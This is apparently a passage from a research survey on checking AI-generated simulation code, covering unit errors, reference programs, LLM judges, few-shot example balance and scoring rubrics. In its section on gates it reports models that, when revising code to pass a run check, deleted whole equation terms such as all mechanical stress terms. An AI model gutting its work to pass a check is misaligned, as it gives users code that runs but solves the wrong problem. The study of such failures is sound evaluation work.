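Models often got the units wrong, entering a projectile speed of 2 km/s as 2000, as if the scripts used metres per second. The scripts use ångströms per picosecond, so 2 km/s should be 20, and a value of 2000 makes the projectile travel a hundred times too fast. Someone comparing the script with the description could easily mistake 2000 for the right number.

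The study only partly supports running programs, though. Running a script for ten steps is enough to catch a crash, but experts caught wrong settings by applying a checklist to the script. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the automatic stages available as a tool, wrote a niobium script that passed all of them even though the system was the wrong size. The script multiplied by the spacing between atoms once too often, which made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times the intended volume. A human reviewer found the error.

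Holbrook and colleagues now want to monitor the simulation's output instead, for example to check that energy is conserved and that the temperature reaches its target. This would also judge unusual scripts more fairly. One script that the experts accepted starts the atoms at 600 K in a simulation meant to settle at 300 K. A checklist that required 300 K at the start would reject it, but a temperature curve would show what temperature the simulation settled at.

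These studies show that running a program and comparing its output exposes serious errors. None of them also had a judge assess the same programs only by reading the code, so they don't show how many of those errors a judge would have missed.

### Who supplies the right answer

Writing the rules or the correct program takes expert time. Chen and colleagues wrote checking scripts for each of their seven scenarios. Van der Vleuten and colleagues had two scientists prepare reference programs with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then ran each one to find its bugs. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026), which checks the equations in generated physics code, needs an expert's input file for every prompt and an audit to confirm that the two match. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026), which covers formal models of ordinary programs rather than simulations,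 reports that three practitioners spent two months checking and refining the references.

A benchmark can reuse this work for every model it tests. The work is much harder to justify for someone who wants a single simulation, and who wouldn't need to generate it if a correct program already existed.

Measurements or published results can sometimes replace a reference program. *Simthesizer* (2026) generates simulators of the computer systems that serve language models, and compares internal signals such as queue length with those of the real system. Hardware that isn't on sale yet can't be measured, so for that it uses results from earlier work. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* describes an attempt to rebuild two published healthcare simulations with a language model. The rebuilds took 22 and 31 rounds of expert guidance, and only one reproduced the published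 results.

Comparing traces with a reference can also penalise a valid alternative. For the grid scan, GPT-5 wrote a zigzag path, which covers the same points with less motor movement. The developers consider it correct, but it scored only 0.65 because its trace visits the points in a different order. On another task, a Qwen2.5-Coder program that called a nonexistent function scored 0.60, which is barely lower. A pass mark high enough to exclude that program by a safe margin would also wrongly reject the zigzag scan.

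Even experts lose points for reasonable choices that the references don't share, such as whether to return the sample to its starting position after a scan. Two scientists who work with the instrument wrote and debugged their own code for the 20 harder tasks, and averaged 93.5 and 84.6 out of 100. On a strict version of the test, which requires the same values in the same order at a similar pace, they passed only 55 and 40 per cent of the tasks. The developers already accept a match with any of several references, but they have fewer than five for each task.

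Rules can allow for more variety than a reference program, but whoever writes them must still choose one reading of the description. If a programmer measures the 15 m from the car's front bumper, the centre of an average car is about 17 m away when the pedestrian starts. The program would then break the distance rule in the table, even though the description allows that reading.

Chen and colleagues made their descriptions strict to avoid such disputes, and they acknowledge that real requests are often incomplete. Even their packet description is somewhat ambiguous. The sender has to prepare for 10 ms before sending "each packet", and must resend a packet if no acknowledgement comes within 20 ms. They don't explicitly state whether a resent packet needs preparing again, so the second attempt could be due after 20 or 30 ms.

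### Random draws and untried inputs

Two correct programs can produce different traces simply because they draw different random numbers. Giving both the same seed, the number that starts the random sequence, may not help, because one program might draw the weather first and the other the position of the car. Chen and colleagues get round this in the packet scenario by replacing chance with a formula. Each channel stores a number *x*, and updates it whenever a packet arrives:

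new *x* = remainder of (17 × old *x* + 11) ÷ 100

The channel drops the packet if the new number is below 10. With the default starting value of 42, the first four numbers are 25, 36, 23 and 2, so every correct program must drop the fourth packet that arrives.

Fixing the seed can also hide a fault. If the pedestrian program draws wet weather with a particular seed, it will pass the weather rule every time the test is repeated. Using several seeds is safer. With 15 wet presets out of 22, the chance that ten independent runs all draw wet weather is (15/22)¹⁰, or about 2 per cent.

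Timing varies too when a simulator runs in real time. Van der Vleuten and colleagues compared each correct program with itself, and only 89 per cent passed the strict test on the short tasks. The rest failed because of small delays in the simulated devices. The looser score was much steadier, at 98 out of 100.

A more basic limit is that a run tests only the inputs it uses. The pedestrian program never uses `CAR_SPEED`, but this breaks none of the three rules, so a tester would have to think of changing the value to discover the problem. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore calls for testing how a generated simulator responds to interventions.

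GPT-5's zigzag program has a similar weakness. It uses only relative moves and never goes to the corner where the scan should begin, so it covered the right area only because the simulated sample started at zero. From any other position, it would scan the wrong part of the sample. A careful reader could notice this in the code without running it from a second starting point.

### Checks written by a language model

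A language model could write the checks to reduce the effort required from people. *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) describes this approach for packaged simulations that a tester can run without seeing the code. The model proposes test goals, then writes plans that specify inputs and the conditions the output must meet. In one plan for a cooling system, the engine's load jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 after 150 seconds while the target oil temperature stays at 70. A model can easily produce many such plans, which would help cover inputs that might otherwise go untried.

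The method still depends on an expert, who reviews the model's work twice before anything runs. The expert first discards goals that are unrealistic or get the system's behaviour wrong, then checks the plans for safe limits, sensible ranges and correct relations between inputs and outputs. Holbrook and colleagues also see a need for expert judgment. They expect models to write routines that test whether energy is conserved, but think an expert has to decide which tests suit a given simulation.

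A model may misread a description the same way when writing both the script and its check. If it mistakenly treats LAMMPS speeds as metres per second, it could put 2000 in the script and then write a check that expects 2000. The script would pass, which might make an engineer less likely to look further. Using a different model for the checks reduces this risk, but models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes.

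A person can review a generated check fairly easily, which is one advantage it has over a generated score. An engineer who has never seen Scenic can tell whether "the car is 13.5 to 15.5 m away when the pedestrian starts" is a fair reading of the description. Once the engineer approves that rule, it can be used to check every program generated from the same text.

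## The case for automatic checks first and a judge for what remains

Some developers let software check everything it can, such as whether a simulation runs and whether its numbers are right. They ask a language model to score only what is left, typically questions like whether a method suits the problem.

Running automatic checks first should also make the judge's verdicts more reliable. In the earlier example, 54 of 1,000 programs work, and an imaginary judge accepts 90 per cent of working programs and 10 per cent of faulty ones. Without the checks, only about one in three of the programs the judge accepts work. If the checks first remove nine in ten of the faulty programs and none of the working ones, the judge accepts about 49 working programs and 9 faulty ones, so more than four in five of the accepted programs work. The real gain would probably be smaller, because faults that get past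 the checks may also be harder for the judge to detect.

In their LAMMPS study, Holbrook and colleagues also run automatic checks first, but they leave the final judgment to human experts, who they think should stay responsible for scientific validity. The question is how much of that judgment a model can take over.

### Fourteen evaluators for PETSc programs

*An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that uses a model for part of the evaluation. PETSc is a library of more than 6,000 functions for solving large systems of equations, often on many processors at once. Four of the framework's six tasks are simulations, including water seeping through porous ground and a fluid flowing in two dimensions. The other two cover optimisation and moving data between processors. The model being tested gets a plain-language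 description with the equations, the boundary conditions and any implementation requirements, and has one attempt to write the program.

| Stage | Evaluators without a language model | Evaluators with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | Compilation, execution, memory safety, correct use of PETSc's functions | None |
| Measurements | Numerical accuracy, running time | None |
| Quality | Error handling, suitability for parallel computing | Readability, code style, documentation, choice of algorithm, choice of solver, best practices |

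A program that fails any gate scores zero and goes no further. If it passes, software compares its output with that of an expert's program and turns the relative error ε into a score:

accuracy = exp(−ε/τ), where τ is 10⁻⁶ by default

It also times the run. The language model looks at the code only after these checks, and simple automatic rules or code analysis help it with three of its six evaluations. The order is fixed, so the judge can't skip a check. Other developers let the judge decide what evidence to collect, but *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds uneven gains when it compares five such judges on tests of human preference.

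Each evaluator has to give a confidence and its reasons along with its result. For the automatic evaluators the confidence is a fixed number, usually 1. The memory check gets only 0.7 if it runs without Valgrind, a tool that tracks a program's use of memory. The language model states its own confidence. The framework sorts the evaluators into five categories and averages the scores in each:

category score = Σ(confidence × score) ÷ Σ(confidence)

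This formula gives a low-confidence judgment less weight only when the category also contains a result with higher confidence. All three evaluators in the code category use the language model. If each reported a confidence of 0.2, the result would be the same as if each had reported 1. The detailed report would show the low confidence, but the total wouldn't change.

Three models made a total of 54 attempts, and 25 scored zero because the program failed to compile or crashed. The 29 programs that ran were mostly easy to read, but they scored poorly on PETSc's conventions. Twenty of them scored exactly 0.30 for error handling, largely because the models hadn't wrapped their calls in `PetscCall()`, the library's current way of catching errors. Comparing outputs wouldn't have revealed this, but an evaluator that doesn't use a language model did.

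### How far to trust the model's share

Zhang and colleagues describe the language model's scores as signals to assist an expert, not as ground truth. The scores can vary from run to run, and a judge may score certain styles or models higher. GPT-5.2 was both the judge and one of the three models under test. It came last, so any bias towards its own code wasn't strong enough to decide the ranking, but a smaller bias is still possible.

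The main reason for caution is that nobody has compared the scores with the opinions of independent PETSc experts. The revised paper, from July 2026 or later, still leaves this for future work, and there seems to be no published comparison since.

The revision does add a second judge. Claude Opus 4.6 rescored 12 programs that GPT-5.2 had already scored, and the totals differed by 1.1 points out of 100 on average and by 4.5 at most. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because most of each total comes from automatic evaluators, whose scores are the same whichever model is the judge. With the default weights, the language model controls at most about 37 points: 30 for the code and the choice of method, and about a third of the 20 for PETSc's conventions. The average difference is about 3 per cent of those 37 points and the largest is 12 per cent. The two judges' scores are still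 close, but both could differ from an expert's.

None of the model's six evaluations directly tests whether the program matches its description. For that, the framework relies mainly on comparing outputs, which cannot distinguish two different programs that produce the same numbers. For example, the description of the porous-ground task requires finite elements, a method that divides the ground into small pieces and approximates the solution on each. PETSc's tutorials solve a similar problem with finite differences, which work on a grid of points. A program that used the tutorials' method could produce accurate numbers without following the description. The judge could catch this when it evaluates the choice of algorithm.

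### A "Judge Agent" that does mathematics

Yang (2026) relies more on automatic checks in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*. The Judge Agent applies standard tests from numerical analysis, the mathematics of approximate calculation, instead of scoring programs by reading them, as SimBench's judge does.

A language model first turns the user's request into a specification that lists the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary and starting conditions, the quantities to compute and the acceptable error. Before anything runs, the Judge Agent makes five checks. It checks that the units agree, that the boundary and starting conditions are compatible, that the type of problem is right and that the calculation is within the available computing resources. It also checks that the problem has a single stable solution and that the chosen method will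 converge on it. If a check fails, the system can redesign its approach up to three times before stopping. After the run, an audit looks for results that break physical laws, such as negative concentrations or mass that appears without a source.

One test problem is methane ignition, where some reactions are about ten billion times faster than others. A common method called RK4 would need impractically small time steps to follow the fastest reactions, so the Judge Agent rejects it for any problem where the ratio of the fastest to the slowest rate is above a million. The PETSc framework instead leaves judging the choice of solver mostly to the language model. The work that remains for a judge therefore depends partly on how much expert knowledge the developers have turned into rules.

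Yang's main result is a drop in silent failures, where the system returns a plausible answer that is outside the acceptable error and gives no warning. The 134 test cases consist of 12 problems that Yang used to design the checks, 72 from outside scientists and 50 written to break the system. Without the Judge Agent, 56 cases (42 per cent) failed silently. The checks before the run cut this to 8, and the audit cut it to 2 (1.5 per cent). However, the paper's list of the 50 cases written to break the system shows three that the audit missed, which would make the rate 2.2 per cent. A silent failure disappears from the count when the system refuses the task or flags the answer, so the drop doesn't mean that all the other programs were right.

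The 72 outside tasks are better evidence. Twelve scientists each submitted six problems they had already solved, and a coordinator from outside the company collected them before the system ran any. A task counts as a success if the answer is close enough to the scientist's result and comes with an automatically calculated limit on its error. By that standard, 64 tasks (89 per cent) succeeded, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 95 per cent. The audit raised objections to six of the 64, most of which were settled after consultation. Of the other eight tasks, the system rejected five, ran out of memory on two and got one wrong.

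Without the Judge Agent, only 38 of the 72 succeeded. Some of that difference may come from the redesigns, since the version without the Judge Agent apparently got only one attempt. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same number of attempts. Yang also founded the company that develops the system. Three outside researchers reproduced the results on the 12 design problems, but the larger trial still needs an independent repeat.

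The specification is the weakest part of the check against a description, because a language model writes it. When Yang tried 20 vague or incomplete requests, the model wrote the wrong equations for four. Yang reports in one place that the Judge Agent caught all four and in another that it catches three-quarters of such errors. Some errors would be very hard for it to catch. For example, if the request gives a thermal conductivity of 3 and the specification has 0.3, the units still agree, the problem still has a stable solution and the simulation still conserves energy. The scientists in the trial could spot such an error because they had their own results, but most users won't have any.

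### How a total can hide a failed check

An evaluation can find a fault and still give the program a good score. In the PETSc framework, correctness is worth 35 points out of 100, so a program with completely wrong numbers could in principle score 65. With typical marks in the other categories, it would get about 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro's program for a set of fast and slow reactions scored 49 in one run. The code was clean, but it allowed too much error in each time step.

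You also can't tell from the total how large the error was. At the default setting, a relative error of one part in 100,000 gives an accuracy of exp(−10), which is practically zero, and an answer that is wrong by a factor of two also scores practically zero. An engineer might accept the smaller error and would reject the larger one, but programs with these errors could get the same total.

Combining automatic checks can cause the same problem without any language model. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* uses MOOSE, a simulator whose input files consist of named objects. Each object adds a known term to the equations, so software can work out the equations from the file and compare them with the intended ones. The score is the weighted share of checks that the file passes, with weights of 4 for a missing time term, 3 for the wrong main term, 2 for the wrong type of boundary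 or starting condition, and 1 for a wrong value.

Consider a heat simulation with one time term, one main term, two boundary conditions, one starting condition and one conductivity. The weights total 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 14. If only the conductivity is wrong, the score is 1 − 1/14, or 0.93, well above the study's pass mark of 0.85. Yet a conductivity of 0.3 instead of 3 makes heat spread ten times too slowly. In the study, files whose only errors were in values like this one averaged 0.94. The researchers therefore added a separate score for values. Across 22 files, the main score averaged 0.96 and the value score averaged 0.32.

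Developers can avoid this by turning every essential requirement into a gate, or by reporting each result separately. But gates, like any pass/fail result, don't show degrees of failure, so the 25 PETSc programs that scored zero all look equally bad.

A gate can also do harm when a model keeps revising its code to pass it. In the MOOSE study, models repairing their files sometimes deleted whatever seemed to be causing the problem. One removed all the terms for mechanical stress, and its score for the equations fell from 0.61 to zero. After repairs aimed only at getting the files to run, 39 to 40 per cent of the 220 cases ran but had equations that scored below the pass mark. When the models instead received a list of the differences between their equations and the intended ones, the share fell to between 28 and 31 per cent.

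### What the checks leave over

Many checks in mechanics don't need a reference program. *FEM-Bench* (2025) lists several, such as whether forces balance, whether a symmetrical problem has a symmetrical answer and whether results converge as the grid gets finer. But a sound simulation of the wrong thing should also pass these checks, such as a correct simulation of a steel beam when the description asks for an aluminium one.

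To catch the wrong metal, someone has to turn the description into a requirement that software can test. The MOOSE benchmark has experts' files for this, but in everyday use a language model would extract the intended equations from the description. The model may misread the description, and then even an exact comparison would check the program against the wrong equations.

The pedestrian program shows how the work could be divided.

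| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the program run? | The simulator |
| Is the road wet, and does the pedestrian start when the car is 15 m away? | Rules applied to the trace |
| Does the program define a setting that it never uses? | A search of the code |
| Does the pedestrian move like someone stepping out into the road? | A judge |
| Should a wet road also have less grip? | The person who wrote the description |

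Automatic checks can find all three of the program's faults, so the judge has little to do here. It would have more to do if the description were looser. Phrases such as "a busy street" or "an impatient driver" have no agreed measurement, and a rule such as "at least ten cars" only replaces the phrase with one person's interpretation. A judge can assess whether the traffic, speeds and drivers' behaviour together reasonably match what the user asked for. It can also compare the description with the automatic checks and point out anything they don't cover.

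Only the user can answer the question about grip, so a judge should ask rather than guess. Similarly, Yang's system rejected two of the 72 outside tasks because their wording was ambiguous.

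## Can a judge read a simulation language from a manual and a few examples?

A judge can assess only the code it understands, and most language models have seen little code in any particular simulation language. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models write code in 18 special-purpose languages, including Verilog-A, which describes electronic circuits. On average, 31 per cent of the answers passed a syntax check and only 12 per cent did what the task asked. The choice of language accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in that second figure, and the choice of model for 8 per cent.

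More than half of the answers with valid syntax in the study were wrong. A compiler can check a simulation program's syntax, so a judge mostly needs help understanding what the code means. The study left out the leading commercial models, which would probably do better, and reading code may be easier than writing it.

Documentation may provide some of that help. On five of the languages, Zhou and colleagues gained an average of 16 points with a method that adds looked-up material to the prompt and also refines the answer, so the figure doesn't show how much the looked-up material contributed.

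### Choosing the manual excerpt

*ScenicRules* includes the full prompt that its researchers used to turn crash reports into Scenic programs. The prompt begins with an overview of a program's five sections: the map, constants, behaviours, starting positions and objects. It then gives a syntax guide to each section, three example descriptions with their programs, and finally the new description. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program in about 30 seconds.

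The prompt is meant for writing code, and it would mislead a judge. It lists three built-in driving behaviours, which is enough for a model that can choose what to use. But a judge has to read whatever the program contains, and it might conclude that `CrossingBehavior`, which controls the pedestrian in the earlier example, doesn't exist because it isn't on the list. The prompt also includes an instruction to paste in three fixed lines for a different map and simulator, so the pedestrian program's first lines would look wrong to the judge.

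The guide also leaves out details that a judge would need. It doesn't give units for speeds and distances, or the default weather. It describes `left of` as moving an object left by a given distance, but Scenic measures that distance to the object's edge, so `new Car left of spot by 0.5` puts the centre of a two-metre-wide car 1.5 m from the spot.

A better way to build a manual excerpt for a judge is to look up every name in the program and everything the description mentions, noting the arguments, units and default values. The faulty pedestrian program never mentions weather, so an excerpt based on the code alone wouldn't tell the judge that a missing weather line means random weather. The entries should also come from the manual for the version of the language that the simulator runs.

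### A prompt for the pedestrian program

The prompt below puts these parts together. Square brackets mark text that the user would fill in.

```
TASK
Decide whether the Scenic program matches the description.
For each mismatch, quote the code or name what is missing.
Finish with a score from 1 to 5 and ACCEPT or REJECT.
If the verdict depends on something the description leaves
open, write ASK and the question instead.
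```

MANUAL
Units: metres, seconds, metres per second.
A car's position is its centre.
param weather: without it, each run draws a random preset.
FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed): drives along the lane.
CrossingBehavior(actor, threshold=10): the pedestrian waits
until the actor is within threshold metres, then crosses.
[entries for the other names in the program]

Under the judging assumptions, the code may use any town, any car and either side of the road, and may measure distances from the car's centre or front bumper. "Wet" refers to how the road looks, not to its grip. Changing a named setting must change the simulation.

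The judge's examples pair each description with a correct program and a faulty one, and give each program a score and a verdict. For "A cyclist waits 8 m ahead of a car," the correct program gets a 5 and is accepted because the gap is 8 m, even though its variable names are unusual. The faulty program gets a 2 and is rejected because the gap is 80 m. For "A truck is parked in heavy rain," the correct program gets a 5 and is accepted because it sets a preset with heavy rain. The faulty program gets a 2 and is rejected because it has no weather line, so many runs will be dry.

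DESCRIPTION
A car drives at 10 m/s on a wet road. A pedestrian steps
out when the car is 15 m away.

PROGRAM
[the program to judge]
```

The assumptions settle questions that the description leaves open, such as whether a wet road should also have less grip. Without them, the judge would have to guess, perhaps differently for each program. The user should write the assumptions before reading the program. Someone who has already noticed that `CAR_SPEED` does nothing may add the line about named settings because of it, and if the judge then finds that fault, the result is weak evidence that it can find faults without such help.

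### What an example can teach, and what it can give away

Example D, the truck program without a weather line, gives the judge a fact about Scenic's default weather. It also helps set the scale by showing that one missing detail is enough for a 2 and a rejection. But the pedestrian program has the same fault, so the example may give away the expected verdict. The judge could reject the pedestrian program because it resembles D, and the user still wouldn't know whether the judge can find a missing setting without a hint.

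Studies of scored examples rarely separate these effects. The studies described below cover chatbot answers, images, audio, video and similar material. None used a simulation language, so applying their results to Scenic or PyChrono requires inference.

### How many examples

A handful of examples seems to be enough. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can replace one of three human annotators without lowering the group's agreement by more than a small margin. They tried 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets. The models passed in 37 per cent of these without examples and in 35 per cent with five examples. On five of the datasets, the researchers also varied the number of examples from none to 15, and most results changed little after the first three to five. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) cites earlier work that also used three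 to five examples successfully, in that case to generate code.

The averages hide large differences in how examples affected each model. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 80 per cent of datasets, up from 65 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 29 per cent, down from 41 per cent.

Examples may also help more when there is a clear convention to learn. In a text dataset called Loneliness, agreement among the human annotators was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was far lower when a model replaced one annotator, but five examples raised it for all 11 models. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it rose from 0.32 to 0.59. Perhaps the annotators shared an understanding of the task that the models lacked, and the examples conveyed part of it. A simulation language also has many conventions, so the average result may understate how much examples can help a judge of simulation code. However,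 none of the 11 models passed on this dataset, and on a set of photographs where people agreed almost as well, examples lowered agreement for a Llama model from 0.81 to 0.51.

In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four small models that check chatbot answers against rules on matters such as privacy and transparency. Adding five annotated examples per criterion to the prompt raised three models' agreement with a prepared key on 44 cases by 12, 8 and 5 points. The fourth model, Qwen3 1.7B, showed no overall change, but it gained 44 points on one criterion and lost 30 on another. Each criterion had at most ten cases, and Dussert estimates a margin of error of 15 to 30 points on each, so chance could explain much of these two changes. The small models that Omar and colleagues tested didn't pass more often with examples.

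### Whether examples fix the scale

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested whether showing a judge one scored example helps. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored four answers to each question from 1 to 10, and succeeded if the right answer alone had the highest score. Without an example, it succeeded on 71.7 per cent of about 1,700 questions. A scored example of a good answer to another question raised this to 72.4 per cent, and an example of a bad answer raised it to 73.8. Both gains are small given the margin of error of roughly two points. When the researchers averaged eight scores for each answer, the example made no clear difference.

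An example from a different category of question worked as well as one from the same category. If the example helped at all, it probably did so by making the judge's scoring more consistent, since it couldn't have taught the judge much about the subject. For a simulation judge, this would mean that an example about a parked truck could help calibrate scores for a pedestrian scene, but not that it could replace a manual.

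The experiment gives little evidence about pass marks, however, because the judge only had to rank four answers to the same question. An example that lowered every score by two points would have left the result unchanged. With a pass mark of 4 out of 5, a much smaller shift could change which programs the user accepts. The example's score also came from GPT-5.4 itself, not from an expert. Expert-scored examples might bring the judge's pass mark closer to an expert's, but this study didn't test that.

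### The mix of verdicts

The examples in a judge's prompt can also make it more likely to accept answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to accept or reject answers to questions about video clips. The judge read only text and compared each answer with a reference answer. The researchers changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. Human reviewers accepted 113 of the 200 answers in one dataset (56.5 per cent).

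| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers the judge accepted | False acceptances (of 87) | False rejections (of 113) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86% | 66 | 7 |

When three of the four examples were accepted answers, the judge approved about three-quarters of the wrong answers. In a second dataset, the same examples led it to accept 83 per cent of answers, while people accepted 63.5 per cent. Three rejected examples did not have a comparable effect on how often it rejected answers. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already tends to accept answers, so examples can easily strengthen that tendency, but they didn't measure this directly.

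The evidence for the effect is fairly narrow, because only one set of examples had three acceptances, and it also had a different mix of question types from the others. A stronger judge might be less affected by the examples. But the mistake is easy to make and takes little work to avoid. Published simulation programs are usually meant to be correct, so someone who reused the three pairs from a prompt like that of *ScenicRules* would show the judge three acceptances and no rejections. Planting a fault in a copy of each program adds an equal number of rejections. It also gives the judge pairs that differ only in the fault, as in the prompt above, so the judge can't infer the verdict from a program's subject or style.

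With the two balanced sets, the judge was wrong on 35 to 41 per cent of the answers. Its acceptance rate was nearly right because false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out.

The choice of examples can matter, as can their balance. When the prompt had a single example, the acceptance rate on the full test ranged from 53 to 71 per cent depending on which example the researchers drew. Some of that variation came from the model that wrote the answers, because it saw the example too. Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging results over at least four sets of examples.

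### Evidence from code

Most tests of models as judges of code have used common programming languages. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct. Even the best model was often wrong. Models are trained on a great deal of Java and Python, so unfamiliar syntax is unlikely to be the main cause of these errors. A manual may help a model judge Scenic code closer to as well as it judges Python, but even its judgments of Python are unreliable.

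*LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (2025) describes a judge for Bash, a widely used command language. The judge first describes what the code does, then compares that description with what the user asked for. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on the model describing the code correctly, and leaves other programming languages to future work. In a rare language, a judge is most likely to fail at the first step. If it misreads `CrossingBehavior(ego)` as starting the pedestrian at 15 m, even a careful comparison with the user's request won't reveal the fault.

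There is a loose parallel in human languages. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) cites research in which models were worse at rating text outside English, especially in languages with less training material.

The most direct evidence on manuals comes from SimBench. Its judge ranked models better with a manual excerpt and a reference program than with the reference program alone, but the difference could be due to chance. It did poorly with only the manual. A better test, which a user can run on a small scale, would give a judge descriptions and programs in a rare language, with and without the manual, and compare its verdicts with known faults.

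### Testing a primed judge

The first part is a short quiz on the language, with answers that the user has confirmed in the manual or by running the simulator.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the weather if the program doesn't set it? | A random preset in each run |
| When does the pedestrian start with `CrossingBehavior(ego)`? | When the car is within 10 m |
| How far from `spot` is the centre of a car 2 m wide after `new Car left of spot by 0.5`? | 1.5 m |
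| In the faulty program, what changes if `CAR_SPEED` becomes 20? | Nothing |

Asking the questions with and without the manual excerpt shows whether the excerpt helps. To check that the judge is using the excerpt and not relying on memory, the user can change a value in a test copy, for example the default for `threshold` from 10 m to 25 m, and ask again. If the judge still answers 10 m, it is not using the excerpt.

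In the second part, the user makes several copies of the repaired pedestrian program and plants one fault in each. One copy has no weather line, another has a `threshold` of 10, a third has no `threshold`, and a fourth never uses `CAR_SPEED`. The copy without a `threshold` is especially useful because its wrong distance is the default, which appears only in the manual. If the judge finds the written 10 but misses the default, it probably isn't applying the manual.

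The test also needs correct copies, perhaps with new variable names, another town or a pedestrian who comes from the left, because a judge that rejects everything would also catch every planted fault. Running each copy confirms that the planted faults have the intended effect and that the correct copies still work. None of these programs should appear among the examples in the prompt, and the user should remove example D before testing for missing weather.

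A perfect result on a small test is still limited evidence. If a judge finds all *n* planted faults, and those faults are a fair sample of their kind, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is:

highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten faults this is 26 per cent, and for 30 it is just under 10 per cent.

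## Do separate criteria make the score more accurate?

Scoring each criterion separately makes it easier to see why a program lost points, but there is little evidence that it makes the score more accurate. Other parts of the prompt can matter more, such as whether the judge must also propose a fix. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary code or plain text, not simulation programs.

### Four ways to ask for a score

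In the simplest design, the model gives one overall score. *CODEJUDGE* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) shows the weakness of this design with a small Python task, sorting the letters within each word of a sentence. ICE-Score, an earlier judge, rated several answers from 0 to 4 in a single step. Without a reference program, it gave a 2 to both an answer with one small mistake and an empty function. With a reference program, it gave a 3 to both the answer with the mistake and a correct answer written differently.

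Another design deducts points by type of fault. Tong and Zhang give the judge eight types at four levels of severity. A missing import is negligible, an unhandled edge case is small, a logic error is major, and an undefined function is fatal. The judge lists the faults it finds, and a formula turns them into a score from 0 to 1. The answer with the mistake got 0.5, the empty function 0 and the correct answers 1. In most of Tong and Zhang's wider tests, the scores also tracked test results and human ratings better than earlier methods did. But a score of 0.5 doesn't settle whether to accept the code, because the answer that got it is easy to repair but crashes when run.

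With a checklist, the judge first lists every obligation in the description. It then marks each one as satisfied or not and bases its verdict on the list.

The last design has the judge work out what the code does before comparing it with the description. *NL2Bash* is short for turning natural language into Bash commands, and *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* sets out the method for that task:

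1. List the functions that the request requires.
2. Describe everything the code does, working from the code alone.
3. Check that the code covers the required functions, and that the required functions cover the code.

### The pedestrian program under each design

The table shows the results of applying each of the four designs to the pedestrian program with three faults. These are best-case results because they assume the judge reads every line correctly.

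| Design | Result | No wet road | 10 m instead of 15 | `CAR_SPEED` unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | Perhaps 4 out of 5 | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Deductions by category | 55 to 85 out of 100 with SimBench's rubric | Named | Named | Named |
| Checklist of obligations | 3 out of 5 met | Named | Named | Not on the list |
| Behaviour first | Two mismatches and a setting with no effect | Named | Named | Named |

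A judge that gives only an overall score may have noticed all three faults, but the user can't tell.

How well deductions work depends on the categories. SimBench's categories can cover all three faults. Tong and Zhang wrote theirs for general code, so they fit less well. The wrong distance is a logic error and the unused setting is an unnecessary statement, but no category clearly covers a requirement that the program omits. The closest is "incomplete code", which Tong and Zhang class as fatal because they mean unfinished statements.

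For the checklist, the judge would list five obligations: there is a car, it drives at 10 m/s, the road is wet, a pedestrian steps out, and this happens when the car is 15 m away. The program meets three of them. The unused setting isn't on the checklist because the description doesn't mention settings.

A judge that starts with the code might write this:

*A car starts 40 m before a random spot and follows its lane at 10 m/s, the default in `Drive`. The weather is random. A pedestrian waits 3 m to the right of the spot and crosses once the car is within 10 m. `CAR_SPEED` has no effect.*

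Checking the description against this account reveals the missing weather and the wrong distance. Checking the account against the description also reveals anything extra, such as the setting that does nothing. It would reveal a parked lorry that hides the pedestrian, which could change the test's outcome even if the program meets all five obligations. Most extras are harmless, though. For example, the program needs a town and a starting distance, which the description doesn't mention.

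This design depends heavily on the judge reading the code carefully. The judge could easily see `CAR_SPEED = 10` and a car moving at 10 m/s and wrongly report that the constant sets the car's speed. Such mistakes are probably more likely if the judge already knows what the program should do, which is a good reason to keep the description out of the prompt for that step. Comments in the code can mislead the judge in the same way, so it may help to remove them too.

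### When the judge must also explain and fix

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) compared several of these designs on more than 700 short Python programs from three standard collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Three models had to decide whether each program met its description. Every program was correct, so the right answer was always yes. The table gives GPT-4o's recognition rate, the percentage of programs it accepted.

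| What the prompt asks for | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 52.4 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| A verdict and an explanation | 22.0 | 38.2 | 50.0 |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 11.0 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| A checklist of obligations, then a verdict | 72.0 | 48.3 | 70.0 |
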